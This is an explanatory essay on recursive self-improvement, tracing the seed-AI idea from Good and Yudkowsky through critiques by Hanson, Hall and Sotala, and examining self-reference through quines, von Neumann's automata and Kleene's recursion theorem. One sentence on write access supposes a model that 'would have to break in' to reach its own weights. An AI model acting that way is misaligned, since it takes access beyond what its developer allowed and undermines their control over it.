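# Whether an AI Could Understand and Rewrite Its Own Workings

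## The claim, and what an AI system's own workings are

In recursive self-improvement, an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes itself better and, in doing so, becomes better at making further improvements. If these improvements came fast enough, the system would far exceed human ability in a short time, an outcome that the statistician I. J. Good named an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) notes that self-improvement was already among the topics proposed for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name, and that attempts to build such a system then failed for half a century. The belief that a program could go on improving itself indefinitely became known as the "bootstrap fallacy".

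One argument for an intelligence explosion starts from the generality of intelligence. It has no single agreed statement, but its premises are roughly these:

1. Intelligence applies to any subject. A capable enough system can study whatever is open to study and solve problems in it.
2. An intelligent system is one such subject, since it consists of parts that work in some definite way.
3. So a capable enough AI can work out how it functions.
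4. Having worked that out, it can change itself for the better.
5. The changed system is more capable, including at understanding and changing itself, so it can repeat the process.

Few people would dispute the first two premises. But the human brain is also open to study, and neuroscientists still cannot redesign it after more than a century of work. Even if a system can study itself, it remains unclear how far it will get and what instruments and resources it will need. Understanding also does not guarantee control, since astronomers know a good deal about the inside of the sun but cannot change it.

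### From Good to the seed AI

The best-known version of the argument has fewer premises. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

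By definition, a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines, and the open question is whether anyone can build the first one. Good's argument does not require the machine to examine its own workings. It designs other machines, much as an engineer designs engines without knowing how her own visual cortex works. But Good thought that people would need to know more about the human brain, human thought, or both to design the first ultraintelligent machine. He therefore devoted much of his paper to a theory of how assemblies of brain cells might hold memories and meanings.

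In a November 1999 email, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, said he had coined the term "seed AI", which he defined as an AI that understands and can rewrite its own source code (the program text that programmers write). His correspondent asked how he would make a program "understand" anything, and "understand" remains the difficult word in the definition.

Three years later, Yudkowsky (2002) gave a fuller account in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, describing a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. He contrasted it with human evolution and the growth of human culture, two processes that build on their own results. In both, whatever produced the improvements stayed roughly constant. Natural selection did not become more effective as brains grew, and the brains that produced modern science are much the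 same as those that produced stone tools. Yudkowsky called such processes weakly self-improving. In a strongly self-improving process, the improvements change whatever is producing them.

In the early stages, he wrote, a weak AI would understand only small parts of itself and would have to work on those parts using clear measures of performance that its programmers supplied. He argued that its own workings are a complex system like any other, and that being that system does not automatically make it easier to understand. A seed AI would have some advantages, such as better support for inspecting its own low-level operations and perhaps something like a sense organ for code, but its designers would have to build them in.

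In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), Yudkowsky explains why he expected the result of an AI rewriting its own workings to differ from ordinary technical progress. When an engineer designs a bridge, the bridge is the problem at hand, which he called the object level. She draws on knowledge, such as how gravity works, and on knowledge about how to get knowledge, such as science and mathematics. The cognitive level lies beneath both and consists of the brain circuits that do her thinking, which she cannot observe. Natural selection, the process that built those circuits, lies beneath the cognitive level. Humanity has changed its knowledge enormously but has hardly changed these circuits.

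An AI could be given the ordinary programming task of writing a better algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI stores its own memories with the algorithm it is asked to improve, it can install any better one it finds. It will then have used its thinking to rebuild part of the system that does the thinking. Yudkowsky held that this was different in kind from inventing agriculture and using the surplus to feed more inventors.

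The example assumes that X is a separate routine, that the AI can access it, and that somebody can define "better", even though a new routine might store memories faster but retrieve them less accurately. These assumptions are reasonable for a program that people wrote by hand.

Even so, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that a mind could be redesigned very much. In *Is the City-ularity Near?* (2010) he compared minds with cities. Nobody deeply understands why New York works as well as it does. Its value comes from many details that fit together, and people improve it piece by piece because they never know enough to redesign the whole. Hanson argued that minds are like this too. The comparison depends on the assumption that no compact theory of minds can be found, which is a large part of what he and Yudkowsky disagreed about. It still shows that premise 4 covers anything from a small repair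 to a complete rebuild, and that these require very different amounts of understanding.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the seed AI to a much wider readership with *Superintelligence* (2014). His seed AI at first relies on trial and error, information gathering and help from its programmers. Later it understands its own workings well enough to engineer new algorithms that raise its performance. This later stage explicitly includes premises 3 and 4, since it requires the machine to understand itself as well as be the superb designer that Good described.

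### Programs that hold a description of themselves

The idea of a machine with a model of itself dates from the same years as Good's paper. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, predicting in 1966 that a machine would improve "both itself and its model of itself". Computer scientists later made this idea precise, calling it computational reflection. Brian Cantwell Smith developed it for the programming language Lisp in the early 1980s, and Pattie Maes gave a general definition in 1987. A reflective program holds a representation of itself that is causally connected to the program, so a change to either one changes the other.

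In Smith's version, 3-Lisp, the connection ran through the interpreter, the program that reads another program's instructions and carries them out. A 3-Lisp program could contain procedures that ran at the interpreter's level. Such a procedure received the instruction being processed, the current values of the variables and a record of what was due to happen next. It could alter any of these before returning control.

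A much smaller example shows the principle. This program looks up names in an alphabetical phone book:

```
me = {"find": check_every_entry}

def find(name):
    return me["find"](name)

if len(phone_book) > 1000:
    me["find"] = open_at_the_middle
```

The table called `me` records which search method the program uses. Each time the program has to find a name, it runs the method listed there. The last two lines check the size of the phone book and, if it is large, replace the method in the table. From then on, the program opens the book at the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats with the other half. Finding a name among a thousand then takes about ten checks instead of as many as a thousand.

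A comment in the file that reads "this program checks every entry" would also describe the program, but editing it would not change what the program does, because the program never reads the comment. A causal connection between the description and the program's behavior lets the program inspect and change itself, but does not give it understanding. A person wrote both search methods and decided that the program should switch between them at a thousand entries.

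A language model's account of itself is more like the comment than like the table. If someone asks a model how it adds two numbers, it will produce an explanation, which may be right or wrong. Correcting that explanation doesn't change how the model adds.

### Weights, training recipe and scaffold

Yudkowsky's seed AI was to be made entirely of code, but source code is only part of a present-day AI system.

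A language model is a program that continues text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, where the program multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies a few simple operations. The program then outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights determine how probable each continuation is, and so whether the model can translate, write a program or do arithmetic.

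Nobody chooses the weights. They start out random, and the training program adjusts them. It shows the network a stretch of real text, has it predict the next token and computes an error L, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. Then it works out, for every weight w, how L would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the error:

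w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that an engineer sets. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and answers w × 3 when it receives a 3, but the right answer is 6. Let the error be the square of the difference, (3w − 6)², and let η be 0.01. Starting from w = 0, the first step moves the weight to 0.36 and the next to about 0.66. After enough steps it settles at 2. The engineer supplied the example and the rule for adjusting the weight, and the procedure produced the value 2.

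Anyone can see that the network with one weight has learned to double, but large models have hundreds of billions of weights and are trained in several phases. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes the usual order. A network first learns to predict large amounts of human-written text. Later rounds train it to follow instructions or reward it for success at tasks, and over the past year these rounds have begun to use as much computation as the first, or more. The finished model's weights stay fixed when people use it, although each conversation sets off new activity in the network.

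The training recipe is the code that defines the network and adjusts its weights, and the choice of data and settings such as η. The scaffold is the ordinary program around the trained model. It assembles the prompt, passes on the user's words, lets the model run a search or execute code, stores notes for later and calls the model again until a task is done. An AI system's own workings are its weights, training recipe and scaffold.

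| Part | Where it comes from | Size, with an example | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The training program computes them | 405 billion numbers in the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024 | The digits, yes; for the most part, what they do, no |
| Training recipe | Engineers write it, increasingly with AI help | About 600 lines of Python in nanoGPT, a teaching program; far more at a large company | Yes, though the data it points to is too large to read through |
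| Scaffold | Engineers and users write it, increasingly with AI help | About 100 lines for the core of mini-SWE-agent, which lets a model fix software bugs; far more in commercial products | Yes |

The gap between recipe and weights exists even in small models. A competent programmer can read the 600 lines of nanoGPT, written by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in an afternoon. They are enough to train a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, which has 124 million weights. The weights have no names or comments, and nothing marks which ones are involved in remembering and which in grammar. Someone who knows every line of the recipe knows how the weights were produced but cannot tell from that why the model prefers one word to another.

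An AI could read its own source code, but that is less helpful than it sounds. A model given the files can read its recipe and its scaffold, but the level that Yudkowsky called cognitive, where the thinking gets done, lies mainly in the weights. In this respect a language model is closer to a human brain than to the seed AI, because an optimization process produced its most important machinery and left no documentation. One advantage it has over a brain is that every number is recorded exactly, and anyone with the file can copy or alter it.

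The three parts also respond differently to an edit. A change to the scaffold takes effect the next time the program runs. A changed weight takes effect at once, but somebody has to know which weight to change and by how much. An edit to the recipe does nothing to the existing model until someone trains it again, which can take weeks for a large model. In the terms of computational reflection, the recipe describes how to make the system, and its causal connection to the running model is slow and one-way, because changing the weights does not change the recipe.

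### Two things called recursive self-improvement

Much software changes itself without coming close to an intelligence explosion. Yampolskiy sorts self-changing software into three levels. Modification changes the code but not the underlying method, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to escape detection. Improvement makes the program perform better, usually by tuning it against a fixed measure, and the gains soon shrink. Recursive improvement repeatedly replaces the method itself, and each version is better than the last at producing its successor. In his view, inventing a faster type of memory might count as recursive improvement, but buying more memory does not.

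He illustrates dwindling gains with a program that speeds up other programs. If it is run on its own code, it might become 20% faster, then 3% faster on a second pass, and after a few more passes stop getting faster. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that a program can work on itself repeatedly without getting better at making improvements. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software at the recursive level.

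More recent uses of the term are looser. Der Spiegel (2026) explains recursive self-improvement as improvement in a loop, and reports a statement by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that nobody had yet achieved it but that it could arrive before most institutions were ready. Genewein and colleagues define it as AI aiding its own research and development, which yields better AI systems that aid the research further. They add that the "self" is purely structural, and that weak forms of the loop are arguably running already, for instance when AI helps to design chips or search for better network designs. The two statements need not conflict, since a loop in which people still do much of the work is easier to achieve than one that runs by itself.

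Two different processes now go by the same name. In self-rewriting, a single system examines the algorithm it is running on and replaces it with a better one. Yudkowsky described this in 2008 as "directly rewriting your own source code in RAM" (a computer's working memory). In automated AI research, AI systems read papers, write training code, select data, build practice tasks and run experiments, as human researchers do now. The result is a new model with new weights. The old model may have contributed a great deal to the new one without understanding either model's weights.

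The confusion matters because conclusions about one process do not automatically apply to the other. Yudkowsky's expectation of a leap within weeks or hours assumed a system that sees what it is changing and can use the change immediately. Automated research has to wait for training runs and experiments. It also works on the recipe for building a model from outside, by trying things and keeping what scores well, so it has the same difficulty as human research in telling a better model from one that has only learned to pass the tests. But automated research also requires less of the AI. Human researchers built today's models without being able to read the weights, and it is hard to see why artificial researchers would need to read them. If there are many of them and they work fast, progress could still be very quick.

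Genewein and colleagues list three mechanisms of recursive self-improvement, all of which can run without any system understanding its weights. The genetic mechanism improves code and designs, including chip designs. The memetic mechanism works through data, including proofs, tools, notes and other results of past effort that a later system can use or learn from. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by learning from games against itself, improved in this way while its code stayed fixed. In the cooperative mechanism, groups of AI agents divide up the work and put the resources they save into further specialization.

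Some cases fall in between. An AI might use a researcher's tools to study a copy of its own network, find a faulty component and repair it. It would then be researching a system identical to itself, but from outside. Yampolskiy calls recursive self-improvement "direct" only when the system makes all the modifications itself, and "indirect" when people or other programs share the work. He also points out that if most of the code changes from one generation to the next, it becomes unclear what "self" refers to.

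Whichever process is meant, an improvement takes several steps, and the obstacles differ from one part of the system to another. The AI needs access to a file of weights, a code repository, or some internal route to its own states. It has to understand enough to choose a promising change, although trial and error can make up for a good deal of ignorance. It has to make the change without damaging whatever else the altered part was doing, which is a greater worry with weights than with a well-organized program. It then needs an evaluator, meaning a proof, benchmark or judge, to test whether the new version should be kept. The new version has to repeat these steps, and the gains may shrink, as they do for the program that speeds itself up, unless it finds the next improvement more easily than its predecessor found the last.

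## Whether general intelligence brings self-understanding with it

According to premise 3 of the argument from generality, a capable enough AI can work out how it functions. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article he wrote with Ben Goertzel, gives a short defense of this premise. Both men did research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the full breadth of human intellectual ability. They call self-understanding the one absolute prerequisite for an intelligence explosion, and they think any real AGI would have it:

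1. An AGI has every form of intelligence that humans have.
2. By the time somebody builds an AGI, at least some humans will be able to understand its design.
3. So the AGI will be able to understand its design too.

Loosemore and Goertzel qualify this claim. People differ in skill, and a machine just clever enough to run a household might count as an AGI but be no use in a research laboratory, in which case progress would continue at the speed of human thought. They therefore reserve the term "first AGI" for a machine that can compete with the best human minds, and they date the start of the intelligence explosion from the day it "turns up for work" at a laboratory.

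This restriction makes the argument much easier to defend, but the argument no longer depends much on the machine's generality. The machine understands AI design because it is by definition a first-rate AI researcher. Loosemore and Goertzel explicitly set aside whether anyone can build such a machine.

### How far human intelligence reaches

Four years earlier, Hall had asked whether human intelligence itself is general enough for this purpose. He used "universality" to mean a level of ability at which a learning system can improve itself without limit. A system below that level could still build its own equal. If people built an AI as clever as a person, that AI could presumably build another just as clever, and the series could go on forever without any member being better than the last.

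Animals give some reason to doubt that universality exists. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, even with more time or speed, because they cannot form the necessary concepts. Humans might have a similar limit, only higher. Hall also considered an argument from inductive bias, the built-in assumptions every learner needs about what patterns to expect. Strong assumptions speed up learning in some subjects and hinder it in others, so any learner fast enough to be useful may also be limited.

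A counterargument is that people can learn to work with things they can't naturally imagine. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional object, but mathematicians represent such objects, predict their properties and get better at it with practice. Hall found the argument from science as a whole most compelling. Individuals have limited memories and die, but the scientific community carries on, and it has repeatedly replaced its basic ideas with ones that people find deeply unnatural. He could see no upper bound on what the community might learn.

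Hall concluded that universality is possible and that the scientific community has it, though an average individual may fall just short. Perhaps a sped-up AI of average intelligence would only get a lot of work done, while one as intelligent as a research scientist would go on improving itself. Hall's IQ figures for the two cases were rough guesses, and there may still be a limit that nobody has reached yet. Even if he was right, universality is a claim about what a learner can eventually achieve, not about how long it would need to understand a particular thing, such as itself.

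### Which design people understand

Loosemore and Goertzel's second premise, that some humans would understand the design, was easier to accept when people expected to build AI by working out how intelligence works. Soares and Bensinger, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe that expectation in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* They wrote that no approach to AI worked very well in 2003, and that it was reasonable to guess that people would have to understand intelligence before they could make progress. Anyone who did understand it could then build a small, clean AI and leave further improvement to it.

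Under that plan the second premise was almost guaranteed, since people had to understand the design to write the program. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, removed that guarantee by letting people build capable systems without understanding much about intelligence.

Soares and Bensinger think the self-improvement argument survives this change. They say its main purpose was always to show that AI could far exceed human ability, and that seed AI was only one way to get there. A commenter objected that the institute had intended to build a seed AI, and cited its website from about 2006. Soares and Bensinger concede that an AI with a complicated, untidy mind might master some dangerous technology before it could understand itself. They also think it plausible that the first general reasoners could work on their own architecture and gain a good deal from it.

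For today's systems, the second premise holds for the training recipe and the scaffold, although engineers often know that a setting works without knowing why. It fails for the weights, because researchers have worked out only parts of what some networks compute, and nobody can explain how a whole large model works.

An AI with every human ability would therefore understand the recipe for building it but be as puzzled by its weights as human researchers are. To get further, it would have to be better than they are at studying networks, or do far more work. More work would help if people have failed only because there are too many weights for so few people to study, but it would help much less if there is no manageable explanation to find.

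*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) leaves this second possibility open. General intelligence might have a compact theory, as gravity does in general relativity. Or it might be a collection of separate tricks that evolution or training has accumulated one at a time, in which case improving a mind could be slow and difficult even for a very intelligent researcher. Hanson had a similar idea in mind when he compared minds with cities.

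### Are the weights compiled code?

Some skeptics argue that deep learning has made the idea of a seed AI irrelevant. The parts of a large network do not divide neatly into modules with separate jobs, and training a new network can cost from tens of millions to billions of dollars. On this view, no such system will find and fix its own inefficiencies, at least until long after AI has transformed the world by other means.

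One reply to the skeptics is that a model does not need to read its weights to improve itself. A compiler translates source code into the machine instructions that a processor runs, and hardly anyone reads those instructions. To improve a program, a programmer edits the source and compiles it again. In a deep learning system, the training recipe and the scaffold are like the source, and the weights are like the compiled output. On this view, a model that can program can work on the recipe and the scaffold.

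The comparison is right about where to make changes, but it is misleading about what an AI would learn from reading the source. If a calculator program gets long multiplications wrong, a programmer can read the multiplication routine in its source code, find the faulty line, and see why the answers were wrong.

Now suppose a language model makes the same mistakes. Nothing in its training recipe is about multiplication. Whatever method it uses to multiply formed during training and exists only in the weights. An engineer, or an AI doing her job, could add thousands of worked multiplications to the training data and retrain the model, or change the scaffold to give it a calculator. Either change might fix the problem without showing her how the model had been multiplying.

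A third position in the dispute starts from this difficulty. An ordinary program keeps its instructions separate from its data, so a phone book program stays the same when the phone numbers change. The instructions are usually short enough for a programmer to reason about while ignoring most of the data. In a neural network, the same weights both store information and determine how it is processed. Anyone who changes a weight therefore has to consider everything else it affects, and checking that nothing else important has changed could be about as complicated as the network itself.

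The last two positions are compatible, because an AI system can be hard to improve by studying its weights but easy to improve by changing its training recipe.

 

People disagree mostly about how far changes to an AI's code and learning methods can improve it. Skeptics expect each further gain in intelligence to need a disproportionate amount of computation, whatever the code looks like. Others point out that people learn from far less data than language models do, and conclude that much better learning methods must be possible.

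Readable code can leave room for large gains. Sotala cites a benchmark problem in production planning that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. But this was a single, well-defined problem, and the people who improved the algorithms could see exactly how the old ones worked.

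### People can read their DNA

Humans are generally intelligent and can read their own DNA, but that is evidently not enough to start an intelligence explosion. The opening post of *The first AI probably won't be very smart*, a discussion from around January 2014 on the internet forum LessWrong, used humans as a counterexample. It pointed out that anyone could get their own "source code" for a few thousand dollars, but nobody had used it for this.

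Other participants replied that DNA is the wrong thing to read, because it specifies how to build a brain, not how the finished brain thinks. One of them compared it to the source code of a robot that builds brains. DNA is also extremely hard to understand, since it evolved without anyone needing to read it. An experimenter who altered a few letters would have to wait years to find out whether the resulting person was cleverer.

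Another reply was that being able to change one's own workings matters more than being able to inspect them. Even someone who knew exactly which connections in her brain to strengthen could not reach them one by one, whereas software can in principle change any part of itself. One participant went further than the original objection and suspected that any mind must be too complex to understand itself, which is more a claim about logic than about brains.

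The reply that DNA is the wrong thing to read also applies to language models. A training recipe relates to the weights roughly as a genome relates to a brain, with training data in place of childhood experience, so a model that reads its recipe is also reading the wrong thing. The recipe's great advantage over the genome is that people wrote it for other people to read.

| | Can anyone read it out in full? | Does anyone understand it? | Can anyone change a chosen part? |
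|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome | Yes | In small part | Yes, in cells and embryos, with a risk of unintended changes |
| Wiring of a living human brain | No | In small part | Only crudely, with drugs, electrodes or surgery |
| Training recipe | Yes, though the data is too large for one person to read | Mostly | Yes |
| Weights | Yes | In small part | Yes, down to a single number |

Write access depends on permission as well as technology. A model answering questions in a chat window normally has no access to its weights or training recipe, so its developer would have to grant access or the model would have to break in. Access is also of little use to a model that doesn't know what to change. If a neuroscientist had a device that could set the strength of any connection in her brain, she still wouldn't know which settings would make her more intelligent.

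The human example is strong evidence against the idea that an AI could redesign its weights just because it is intelligent and has the file that contains them. It is much weaker evidence against improvement through the training recipe. People have made language models more capable year after year by editing recipes, even though they have not made the human brain more intelligent by editing the genome.

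### Doing without understanding

Sotala notes that a mind trying to modify itself has to understand its architecture well enough to know which changes are sensible. He adds that developers could build an AGI to be easy to understand, and that it might read its own design documents. But he also describes a method that needs much less understanding. A digital mind could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, change each one in a different way, test them all over a long period and delete those that turned out no better. Farmers improved their cattle in much the same way for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

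Because it is software, an AI can also study its mistakes with unusual precision. If it saves its complete state from time to time and records every input in between, it can return to the moment before an error and rerun the same computation. It can then change one thing and see whether the error disappears. People usually remember their conclusions but little of how they reached them, and they can't repeat a thought from the same starting point.

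Copying, pausing and restoring a mind require no knowledge of how it works, but some of the other advantages on Sotala's list require a lot. For instance, he suggests that digital minds could package a skill as a separate module and share it, so that all of them could have what one had learned. That is straightforward only if the skill has clear boundaries inside the mind. Sotala acknowledges that such advantages shrink the harder minds are to understand and modify.

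Loosemore and Goertzel consider the objection that an AGI's software might be too complex for the AGI to improve. They answer that it could leave the software alone and develop faster hardware, and they argue that an AGI thinking a thousand times faster would still count as an intelligence explosion. But designing faster chips requires understanding chips, and the AGI could do it while knowing almost nothing about its own mind. If this fallback works, self-understanding is not the absolute prerequisite they said it was.

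Extra speed can only partly substitute for understanding. It would let an AI finish sooner any research it could have finished anyway. But as Hall's example of the chimpanzees shows, it may not help at all with a problem that the researcher lacks the concepts to solve.

### One mind or a research community

Probably no single person understands the whole design of a large AI system. Different specialists know about the chips, the data, the network and the training code, and they rely on one another for the rest. Humans understand the design as a group, so an AI would have to match the group to understand it as well as they do. An AI as capable as one good engineer might understand only as much of the system as that engineer does.

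Hall reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. He thought AIs could keep improving themselves without limit only once there was a community of them at the level of research scientists, which would make any takeoff slower than people had imagined. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. That prediction has not held up, since AI systems now do a good deal of programming, including at the companies that develop them. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026), a programmer, reproduced on his blog shows that daily spending on coding agents by the company's median researcher rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. However, spending measures how much the agents are used and reveals little about how well they understand what they are working on.

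Once a suitable AI exists, assembling a community could be quick. A human expert takes two or three decades to raise and train, but an AI that became expert in some field could be copied as often as the available hardware allowed. Loosemore and Goertzel regard this copying as one of the most important mechanisms in an intelligence explosion, though they accept that the explosion would start slowly if each copy needed its own supercomputer.

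A community of copies is different from the scenario that Hanson has criticized most. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces an excerpt from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* that describes this scenario, in which a single AI and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find one big innovation in the AI's architecture, and use it to pull ahead. The scenario depends on that one extraordinary discovery, but thousands of competent artificial researchers could make progress through many ordinary ones, as human laboratories do.

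Copies of an AI might also cooperate better than people do. Sotala argues that AGI would differ from companies and universities, which some already consider intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. He says that an organization can add people but cannot make them think faster, that it becomes less efficient as it grows, and that small groups inside it can divert it from its goals. Copies with identical goals would have less reason to work against each other.

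But copies of one model start with the same blind spots. Hall trusted the scientific community partly because its members have different biases. When most geologists rejected continental drift, Alfred Wegener argued for it anyway. A thousand copies of a model that shared the majority's assumptions might all reject the idea, and their agreement would be hardly better evidence than one copy's opinion. Developers can give the copies different instructions and data or mix in other models, though it is unclear how much variety this restores.

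The premise holds only as a claim about research communities. AI systems that together match the abilities of today's AI researchers could understand what those researchers understand, which is most of the recipe and the scaffold but only fragments of the weights. That may be enough for a feedback loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes future systems that handle the entire development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing and refining new AI systems. Human researchers already do this work without reading the weights. Human-level general intelligence would not be enough for an AI to understand its own thinking. It would also need either a source of information about itself that people lack or much better tools for studying networks.

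## What logic allows a system to know about itself

One participant in *The first AI probably won't be very smart* suspected that no mind can understand itself. The usual argument for this is that understanding a system must take more complexity than the system's own thoughts have, since otherwise the system couldn't have produced those thoughts. If this were right, premise 3 would fail on logical grounds, however capable the AI became.

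Another participant replied that people can fully grasp a procedure they could never carry out. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To solve it, the player moves everything above the bottom disc to the spare peg by this same method, moves the bottom disc, and then moves the rest on top of it. A child can understand this rule in an afternoon, but following it with 64 discs requires 2^64 − 1 moves, which would take about 585 billion years at one move a second.

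### Hayek's argument from complexity

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Sensory Order* (1952), stated the objection more carefully. He regarded the mind as an apparatus that classifies things. To explain an event, the brain builds a model of it by classifying many elements together, and the model shows how the result would change if one element were different. Hayek argued that such an apparatus must be more complex than whatever it classifies, so no brain could fully explain itself or any other equally complex brain.

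He measured an object's complexity by the number of properties the apparatus uses to classify it, and the apparatus's complexity by the number of classes it can tell apart. Suppose a machine sorts parcels by ten yes-or-no properties, such as heavy or light and fragile or sturdy. These can combine in 2^10, or 1,024, ways, and the machine must be able to respond differently to each combination. A machine that classified sorting machines would have to be still more complex, because there are 2^1,024 ways just to divide the 1,024 combinations between two bins.

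Hayek also gave the example of a calculating machine that cannot show a number above 999,999,999. It can perform 500,000,000 additions of two different numbers that add up to that total, another 499,999,999 that add up to one less, and so on. The machine therefore cannot show how many different calculations it can do.

Hayek distinguished explaining how something works in principle from explaining it in detail. Someone may know how waves form on water without being able to predict the shape of a particular wave on the ocean. Hayek thought a brain could explain how it works in principle, but could not explain or predict its own operations in particular circumstances. He allowed that people who knew the principle might build a machine that reproduced a brain completely and predicted what it would do.

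The argument is weak because it compares a single object with everything the apparatus could distinguish. To understand one particular sorting machine, an observer has to represent that machine, not every machine that could be built. The calculator's problem is simpler, because its display is just too small to show how many additions of two different numbers it can perform. That number is exactly 500,000,000 squared, which has 18 digits. An operator can work it out by multiplying 5 by 5 and counting the zeros, or by doing the sum in sections and writing the partial results on paper.

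The mathematician John von Neumann, in *Rigorous Theories of Control and Information*, one of five lectures he gave in 1949, explained how a machine can handle something more complex than itself. His example was Alan Turing's universal machine, a simple device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. To imitate another machine, it needs a table on the tape listing what that machine would do in every state and for every symbol. The universal machine looks up the right entry, carries it out, writes down the new state and repeats. The other machine can be far more complicated because the extra complexity goes into the table. Von Neumann added that a device below a certain minimum complexity cannot do this, whatever instructions it is given.

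Hayek's limit partly holds for a machine with no storage beyond its own parts. If a computer's memory is full of data with no pattern, it has no room for a second copy. But people and AI systems can get around this by using external storage, such as paper or disks.

### A program that contains its own text

Hayek also argued, without relying on a measure of complexity, that a full account of how the mind pictures the world would have to include a picture of that picture, then a picture of that one, and so on without end. Programs seem to face the same regress, because if a program contains a complete copy of its own text, the copy must contain a copy too.

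Programmers escape the regress with a quine, a program that prints its own text without reading it from a file. Here is one in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a text template for the whole program under the name `s`. The template begins with `s = `, leaves a gap at `%r`, starts a new line at `\n`, and ends with the program's second line. In a Python template like this, a doubled percent sign stands for an ordinary one.

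In the second line, `s % s` fills the gap in the template with the template's own text, in quotation marks. The result is the complete two-line program, which `print` displays. The template avoids an infinite regress because it has a gap where its own text should go. The program uses the same text both as the template and as the material that fills the gap.

Once a program has rebuilt its own text, it can do other things with it. This version measures itself:

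```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nprint(len(me))'
me = s % s
print(len(me))
```

The program prints 67, the number of characters in its three lines, including the two line breaks. A programmer could replace the last line with one that searches the program's text for errors, or one that changes an instruction and runs the result. A complete and exact self-description is therefore easy to produce and requires no more understanding than the phone book program had.

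### Von Neumann's blueprint

Von Neumann used the same method for machines that build machines. He imagined an automaton floating among an unlimited supply of parts, which it could pick up and join together. It has a constructor, A, which builds whatever a blueprint describes; a copier, B, which duplicates a blueprint without interpreting it; and a controller, C. It also carries a blueprint of A, B and C. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, take this design as their starting point and describe how it reproduces:

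1. The controller has the copier make two copies of the blueprint.
2. The constructor follows one copy and builds a new A, B and C.
3. The controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

The blueprint describes the machine but not the blueprint, just as the quine's template leaves out its own text.

Von Neumann wanted to know how machines could produce machines more complicated than themselves. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university notes on his lectures, he considered self-replication trivial, since crystals achieve it without becoming more complex. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* includes the related point that replication requires far less than a constructor able to build anything.

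Von Neumann's answer involves an extra part, D, which plays no role in copying. A chance change to the blueprint for A, B or C can leave the offspring unable to reproduce, but a change to the blueprint for D gives offspring that differ from the parent and still reproduce. Natural selection can accumulate such changes. He concluded that machines below a "critical size" of complexity can build only things simpler than themselves, while above it each generation can be more complex than the one before, though he never defined complexity precisely. His machines could cross this threshold without understanding their blueprints, because the changes happen by accident and the environment determines which ones last.

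### Kleene's recursion theorem

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a general result that covers both the quine and the automaton. His second recursion theorem, in the form that Zhang and colleagues use, states that for every total computable function f there is a program e such that

φ[e] ≃ φ[f(e)]

f is any mechanical procedure that takes the text of a program, always finishes, and produces the text of a program. φ[e] means whatever program e computes, and ≃ means that two programs give the same output for every input. So for any f, some program e behaves like the program that f makes from e's text. If f turns every text x into the program "print x", then e is a quine. If f turns x into "print the number of characters in x", then e prints the length of its own text, like the program that prints 67.

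To construct e, let d(u) be the program that runs u on u's own text, treats the output as another program, and runs that. Let v be a program that computes f(d(u)) when it receives u, and let e = d(v). When e runs, it first runs v on v's own text and gets f(d(v)), which is f(e) because d(v) is e. It then runs f(e).

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own text, so a programmer can write "let x be the text of this program" at the top of any program. The theorem also limits self-improvement. For any mechanical procedure that rewrites programs, there is some program that computes exactly the same thing after being rewritten. No single procedure can therefore improve the answers of every program, although it might make such a program faster, since the theorem concerns only outputs.

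### What a program cannot foresee

A program that has its own text can also simulate itself. Given a procedure that simulates any program for at most T steps, Kleene's theorem guarantees that there is a program that simulates its own behavior for up to T steps. The mathematician Nigel Cutland named this program "introspection". T has to be finite because the theorem covers only procedures that always finish, and simulating a program that runs forever would never finish.

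Self-simulation is also slow. Suppose a program needs ten steps of work to simulate one step. After a million steps, it has simulated the first 100,000 steps of its own run. That simulated run contains its own simulation, which has reached step 10,000, and the one inside that has reached step 1,000. However long the program runs, it simulates only the first tenth of what it has already done, so it needs a shortcut to predict what it will do next.

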